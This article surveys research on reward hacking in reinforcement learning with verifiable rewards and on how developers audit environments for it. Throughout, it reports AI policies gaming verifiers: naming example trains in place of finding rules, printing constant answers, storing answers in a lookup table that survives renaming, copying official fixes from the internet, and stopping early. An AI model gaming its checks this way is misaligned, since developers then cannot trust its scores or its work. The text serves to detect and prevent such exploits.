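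Another experiment by Alam and Rastogi shows why developers should audit before training. They rewarded only the first step of the scheduling algorithm, a correctly sorted list of activities. The policy began to give the whole sorted list as its final answer, ignoring overlaps, and its scheduling accuracy fell to almost zero. They then used this reward for the first 10, 20 or 30 updates before switching to the answer-only reward. The policy recovered when they switched after 10 updates, but had great difficulty recovering when they switched after 20 or 30. After 30, it failed to improve even on the training instances.

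GRPO makes this kind of trap likely, because a group of identical wrong answers gives the policy no learning signal. In the toy model, the factor p(1 − p) has the same effect. If a repair makes a shortcut worthless and reasoning succeeds 20 percent of the time, a policy that uses the shortcut on 90 percent of instances takes 66 units to get down to 50 percent, and one that uses it on 99 percent takes 541. A developer who discovers a shortcut late in training may therefore have to return to an earlier version of the policy as well as repair the generator. The sorting experiment deliberately changed the reward and did not involve flawed instances, so it shows that bad behavior can persist, but not how often shortcuts in generated puzzles do.

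### Forty tasks from Reasoning Gym

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* provides the broadest evidence on generated tasks. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 Reasoning Gym tasks, with 20,000 instances per task, and measured whether the policy's written reasoning was related to its answers.

To measure causal importance, they cut the reasoning off after each token and make the policy answer immediately. They compare the probability of the policy's final answer at that point with its probability after the full reasoning, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. The score is the average divergence over all the cuts. It is close to zero if the policy already gives its final answer a probability near one before writing any reasoning.

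Their measure of sufficiency tests whether the reasoning contains enough to reach the answer without the original question. The researchers delete the final answer from the text and give the rest to another language model, once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if that model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Reasoning that works through each step should score well because the question adds little to it, while a vague plan such as "apply the operations in order" should score badly. The test is lenient, since the reasoning may skip steps as long as the other model can still reach the same answer.

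During training, causal importance declined on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency declined on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The reasoning sometimes became absurd. On futoshiki, a number puzzle similar to sudoku, one model eventually wrote the placeholder from its instructions, "reasoning process here".

The researchers then trained new copies of the model to answer directly, with otherwise identical settings. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the policies that wrote out their reasoning were on average 5.3 points less accurate than those that answered directly. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. Written reasoning therefore did not improve average accuracy on the tasks below 0.15, and the policy must have been getting its answers some other way.

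That other way could be a shortcut or silent computation. Two of the low-scoring tasks ask the model to rotate a matrix and to count the 1s in a binary number. A model might solve small cases of either without writing anything down. The study didn't run any baseline solvers, so its scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Its task selection makes obvious shortcuts less likely, because the researchers left out tasks the model already did well on and preferred those with more than two possible answers.

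High scores don't rule out shortcuts either. Suppose a policy solves the coin puzzle by listing the greedy choices, "4, then 1, then 1". It uses its written reasoning to get the answer, and anyone could follow that reasoning, so it would score high on both measures even though it uses the greedy rule that a baseline audit would flag.

A further experiment suggests that some of the low-scoring policies had converged on a poor method. The researchers took eight tasks with scores near zero and fine-tuned the model on worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini, before RLVR. Without this step, accuracy levelled off at around 30 percent. With the larger sets of solutions, it reached roughly 50 to 63 percent, and both measures also rose. The original policies had earned much less reward than was available, as in the two-digit example. The experiment doesn't show whether the worked solutions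 made the policy more likely to attempt reasoning or taught it new steps.

The result was different on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, where RLVR raised accuracy from 11 to 56 percent, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Policies evidently learn to rely on written reasoning when they can solve few problems without it.

The 40 Reasoning Gym tasks would be a good place to test whether audits predict what reinforcement learning learns, which has not yet been done. Anyone can generate new instances, run baselines on them and sample the starting policy to estimate how often it already gives the baselines' answers. If audits are predictive, policies trained on the tasks where they are expected to adopt the baseline most should repeat its mistakes, and copies of the starting policy trained on repaired generators should not.

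## Exploits that fixed baselines miss

Audits can't predict whether a policy will use a method that nobody thought to test, even if they turn out to predict which baselines it will imitate. Baseline solvers give ordinary answers, but a policy can also combine a regularity in the instances with a gap in the verifier. The policy changes as it trains, so it may discover a method late in the run that it never tried at the start.

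*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an AI agent that had to write one strong program for CoreWars, a game in which small programs fight inside a simulated computer. The test ran 100 consecutive rounds against each opponent and let the program keep a memory between rounds. The agent therefore wrote a program that alternated between two stock strategies, counted which one won more often, and used that one for the remaining rounds. Trying each stock strategy as a baseline would have shown a developer how well each does alone, but not how much a program could gain by choosing between them for each opponent.

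### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

The train puzzles, in which models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a rule, are a simpler case. Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of 250. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original verifier but failed once the trains and cars had new names. The table covers every model that took a shortcut, and shows GPT-5-mini at three settings of reasoning effort, which control how much it reasons before answering:

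| Model | Shortcuts: basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |

GPT-5-mini's shortcut total rises from 0 at low effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. (The paper's text gives 84, but its counts by tier add up to 83.) Helff and colleagues suggest that some of the extra computation goes into finding shortcuts. Much of it also went into finding rules, since on the two harder tiers high effort produced about 210 more real solutions and 82 more shortcuts than low effort.

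Shortcuts were much more common on harder puzzles, but about three quarters of the shortcuts came from one model, GPT-5-nano. It took a shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles and found a real rule for only about 3 percent. Under the original verifier, it would have scored about 77 percent on these puzzles, well ahead of GPT-5's 50 percent.

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, report a similar trend on science and maths questions. They looked for solutions that reach the right answer by guessing or numerical search instead of the derivation the question was meant to test. The share was 2.2 percent on common problems, 28.3 percent on Olympiad problems and 37.4 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. Their automatic judge missed about 39 percent of the cases human experts had confirmed, so the true shares may be higher. These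 collections differ in more than difficulty, but the trend makes sense if guessing, like other shortcuts, takes no more effort on harder problems.

The comparison between models is less clear evidence that RLVR causes the shortcuts. None of the eight models that Helff and colleagues classify as trained without RLVR took any shortcuts. But they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models took none either, even though they were trained with RLVR. The third, Olmo-3.1, had a longer period of RLVR and took 13.

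The two training runs that differed only in the verifier are better evidence. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained with the original verifier, the researchers also calculated the reward it would have received under the renaming check. The two rewards rose together until around step 250, then diverged. By step 500, the reward from the original verifier was about 3.5 points higher (the maximum was 10). Anyone who had inspected the model's answers at step 200 would have found little wrong, and the reward that developers normally watch kept rising afterwards.

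A one-line baseline that copies the names of the eastbound trains from the prompt would have scored 100 percent under the original verifier, so the exploit could have been found before any model was trained. An ordinary weak solver, such as one that always answers "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car", would have failed on most puzzles, and its low score would have made the task seem safe from exploits.

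The renaming check can also miss an exploit. A policy could list the eastbound trains by a full description of each train's cars instead of by name. Renaming doesn't change colours or lengths, so this list would still pass as long as no westbound train matched a description. It would also earn the same reward under both verifiers, so the near-zero gap in the second training run can't rule it out. Testing each rule on new trains, labelled by the generator's rule, would catch both lists of names and lists of descriptions.

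### Outputs that don't attempt the task

Audits should therefore include degenerate outputs as well as simple solvers. A degenerate output makes no attempt at the task, such as an empty response, a copy of the prompt, the examples returned unchanged or every possible answer at once. A developer can test the same few outputs on any task without first guessing where the task is weak. The lone bracket that Lyu and colleagues' verifier accepted as a correct answer belongs in this set too.

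An agent can score well by doing nothing. τ-bench tests customer-service agents and grades them mainly by whether the company's database ends up in the correct state. In some of its tasks, the customer asks for a refund that the rules forbid, so the correct response is to refuse and leave the database unchanged. An agent that stops immediately can pass these tasks because it also changes nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. If a task also requires the reply to include a short text, such as "4", an agent could pass by sending the customer all the data it has.

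*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found, without running a language model, that an empty record satisfies 5 of 115 retail tasks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* describes an agent that, in a different benchmark, read a book chapter, stopped without writing the requested summary, and received full credit. An RLVR update would have reinforced this behaviour even though the agent wasn't trying to cheat.

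### What one training run turned up

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) give an unusually detailed record of the exploits that appeared during a large training run. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents. The training used 147 environments, each with a set of tasks, files and tools for the agents to use, and a verifier. Most of the tasks are much larger than the puzzles discussed so far, and some require the agents to write a whole compiler or database.

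The team audited the environments before training. During the run, it audited them again every one to three days, using 10,000 to 100,000 sessions each time. It used automatic checks to look for suspicious actions and for unusual numbers of sessions with exactly the same score. It also rebuilt the work submitted in the three best sessions in each environment and checked what that work actually did.

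In total, the team made 305 fixes in the code of 114 environments. Many of these fixed problems unrelated to exploits, such as failures that killed sessions (49 environments) and misgraded or broken tasks (34 environments). The table lists the categories that Zarov and colleagues classify as reward hacks, and an environment can appear in more than one row. The checks in the last column follow from their descriptions of the problems, but they did not test these checks.

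| Problem | Environments | Cheap check that might have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages revealed the answer or hidden tests | 60 | Search everything the model can read for the answer |
| A constant or copied answer earned much of the score | 16 | Submit constant and copied answers |
| The submission passed its work to an existing program | 15 | Submit something that only calls that program |
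| The solution was recoverable from files or the network | 14 | The same search, for files only |
| Poor reward design, such as passive play earning as much as winning | 11 | Do nothing |
| The submission stored the answers to public test cases | 2 | Lookup that ignores superficial changes |

Zarov and colleagues call the second row "constant-answer floors", and a fixed audit should have caught nearly all the cases they describe. In one environment, the agents had to write a graphics driver, and the expected result in 93 percent of the visible cases in one group of tests was a compilation failure. The three best scores ran from 0.71 to 0.76, and about 80 percent of each came from always reporting failure in that group. The constant answer alone therefore contributed roughly 0.6, while the best honest driver scored 0.37.

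In another environment, the task was to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Printing "error" for every input earned 75 percent as much as the best honest attempt, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. In a chemistry task, the goal was to identify which substances react to form a given product, and the grader scored each answer by its similarity to the true one. Submitting the product itself scored 0.67, while honest wrong answers averaged between 0.37 and 0.59.

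Constant answers would have missed one of the cases. In a cryptography task, the solver had to accept valid examples and reject invalid ones, and the score multiplied its success rates on the two kinds. Accepting everything gives 1 × 0, which is zero, so the task looks safe. But a solver that accepts each example with probability g, without looking at it, earns on average

g × (1 − g)

which is a quarter when g is one half. A simulated coin-flipper would have scored about 12,200 on this task, eight times as much as a partial but honest solution. The baseline of guessing at random is as cheap as a constant answer, and a developer needs both.

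One of the team's remedies is Youden's J, which adds the two success rates and subtracts 1. A blind guesser then scores g + (1 − g) − 1, which is zero for every g. This works only if the score can go below zero. Suppose each group has one valid and one invalid example, and the verifier rounds negative scores up to zero. A coin-flipper scores 1 when it gets both right, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise, so it again averages a quarter.

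Zarov and colleagues conclude that "the policy is the most thorough auditor", because many of these problems were first found during training, not code review. Baselines can find the constant-answer exploits, but the audits before training missed them. The team now recommends testing that every constant, empty or do-nothing submission scores about zero. These tests take minutes and run before the policy has earned any reward from the flaw.

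### A lookup table that survived renaming

The lookup tables are harder to blame on a missing baseline, because the designers had expected this exploit. In one environment, the agents had to write a compiler, and they could see the programs the verifier would test it on. They also had access to an existing compiler, which they needed for a later step. To stop the agents from storing the right outputs, the verifier also tested each submission on copies of the programs with different names and spacing.

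One agent used the existing compiler to work out the outputs and stored them in a table that ignored names and spacing. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289. A lookup baseline that stored the exact text of each program would have failed on the altered copies, and the developer would have concluded that the defence worked. A lookup that ignored names would have exposed the problem, but only if someone had thought to build it.

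Renaming stopped the lists of train names because a list can't adapt once the policy has written it, but a submitted program runs during the verifier's test and can undo the renaming. When the team altered the programs more deeply, the table failed on 98.6 percent of them. Zarov and colleagues think the only complete fix is to use new programs for each test, much like using a new seed for a generated puzzle.

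Agents often found another exploit after one was blocked. In a set of software repair tasks, the team removed the copies of the official fixes that agents had been finding in the project files. In a later audit, agents got the fixes from the internet instead in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. A baseline that replayed the first exploit would have failed once the copies were removed, making the environment look repaired.

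### Using an agent to search for exploits

An adaptive audit chooses each attempt based on earlier ones. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which covers two models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes one such audit. The team first removed leftover solutions from its environments. It then had a dedicated agent look for ways to earn the reward without doing the task, starting from exploits seen in early experiments. The agent found many exploits that the team had not seen in training and whose causes the cleaning had not removed. The team made repairs and reran the agent until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

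The team kept auditing during training because a changing policy might find new exploits. For most coding tasks, a language model also compared the responses in each group, and any response it confirmed had relied on a leaked or external answer received zero reward. For example, if 4 of 16 responses pass the tests and one of those copied a published fix, the average reward is 0.25. The copy would normally have an advantage of 0.75 (this team doesn't divide by the standard deviation). Setting its reward to zero lowers the average to about 0.19, so the copy's advantage becomes −0.19 and that of each other passing response rises to 0.81.

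The share of confirmed exploits stayed below 2 percent throughout training for both models. That is a good result given how many ways there were to cheat, but it excludes any exploits the grader didn't confirm. Each training step used about 25,000 responses, so a step could still include almost 500 confirmed exploits. Without a comparison run that omitted the screening, it is unclear how much of the result came from the agent's search and how much from the later penalty.

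The penalty also works only if the grader catches most uses of an exploit. If an exploit always passes the tests and the grader catches it 80 percent of the time, it still earns an average reward of 0.2, so the policy would learn to use it on tasks where honest attempts succeed 10 percent of the time.

### A scripted exploiter

In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) turned the results of their search into a permanent baseline. An agent runs a simulated online clothes shop for 30 to 365 days. Most of the agent's score depends on the growth of the shop's assets, and the rest on reliable service and regular attendance.

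The researchers examined 756 early trials and searched the code for exploits. Attendance credit, for example, originally depended on the share of working periods attended before the agent stopped, so an agent that quit after 5 of 60 periods got full marks. They also found two faults that penalised honest play, one of which prevented some full refunds from going through. They repaired each fault and wrote a test that fails if the fault returns.

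They then added every exploit to a scripted policy called the exploiter. It is one of six scripted policies that they run whenever they calibrate a task, meaning that they set its scoring scale and pass mark. On the main set of tasks, the average scores were:

| Scripted policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.00 |
| Exploiter | 0.04 |
| Attend but never act | 0.10 |
| Ship every order and decide nothing else | 0.46 |
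| Follow a checklist | 0.64 |
| Prioritise with simple heuristics | 0.76 |

Calibration fails if the exploiter outscores an honest policy. Doing nothing evidently doesn't count as an honest policy, since the exploiter outscores it. This check makes it hard for a later change to the shop to reopen an old exploit unnoticed.

The exploiter's score of 0.04 shows that the repairs worked, but it gives no evidence about exploits missing from the catalogue. The exploiter also does little honest trading, so its low score can't show whether a competent shopkeeper would gain by adding one exploit to an honest strategy. The separate tests cover this for the known exploits. A more direct check would be to give the best heuristic policy one exploit at a time and see whether its score rises.

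Raghuvanshi and colleagues also tried a small amount of automatic search. On one task with a pass mark of 0.72, 300 episodes of random search reached at most 0.21, and 300 episodes of hill-climbing, which keeps small changes that help, reached 0.40. They also trained a 27-billion-parameter model with GRPO, which raised its average score on new tasks from 0.14 to 0.37. A policy that ships every order scores higher than that, so the result is weak evidence of what a stronger policy might discover.

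### Fixed and adaptive audits compared

Running a fixed baseline costs almost nothing, even on 100,000 instances. Searching for exploits with a language model can also be cheap. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model try to write patches for 49 software repair tasks that would pass the tests without properly fixing the bug. Three full runs cost $10.18 in model fees, or about seven cents per task per run.

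Confirming the results takes more work. When Rajan's attacker couldn't see any of the official fix, 31 percent of its apparently successful exploits were the official fix itself. Repairs to the verifier also need checking, because a stricter verifier may reject legitimate solutions. At the scale of *MiMo-V2.6*, grading cost about $330,000, or 12.7 percent of the larger model's $2.6 million reinforcement learning budget, though most of that grading had other purposes.

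Adaptive searches and fixed baselines also find different flaws. An adaptive search can combine steps that nobody had thought to combine, as the agent with the lookup table did. But it usually looks for a way to earn full reward on a particular task, so it can miss a weak regularity. In a detector task where "on" is correct 40 percent of the time instead of 33, an agent that answers "on" and succeeds may just have been lucky. Answering "on" for ten thousand instances would reveal the bias.

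Fixed baselines are much easier to repeat than a model's search for exploits. The same program on the same seed gives the same score, so a developer can attribute any change to the generator or the verifier. Rajan's three runs flagged 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks, but together they flagged 35, so each run missed about a fifth of the combined total. The choice of attacker mattered more, as an older model had flagged only 11 tasks. A rate of exploitable tasks therefore means little unless the developer also names the model used.

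A clean result from a fixed baseline shows only that one rule fails, within a known margin of error. If an adaptive search comes back clean, one searcher has found nothing within its budget, which is far smaller than that of a policy in training. Suppose the policy produces a certain exploit once in 10,000 responses. An audit of 300 responses has a 3 percent chance of including it. A training step with 25,000 responses has a 92 percent chance of producing it at least once, and GRPO will then reinforce it.

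A weaker searcher can also miss exploits that a stronger one finds. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model search for exploits and repair the verifier over as many as 15 rounds. They then let a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, read the verifier's code and asked it to cheat on the repaired tasks. It succeeded 63.1 percent of the time, down from 99.3 percent before the repairs. A single repair based on a batch of up to 15 exploits worked less well, leaving the success rate at 72.5 percent and blocking more honest solutions.

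Similarly, a policy that improves during training can become better at finding exploits than the model that audited its tasks. The developer can instruct recent copies of the policy to search for exploits, then add whatever they find to the fixed baselines, as Raghuvanshi and colleagues did with their exploiter.
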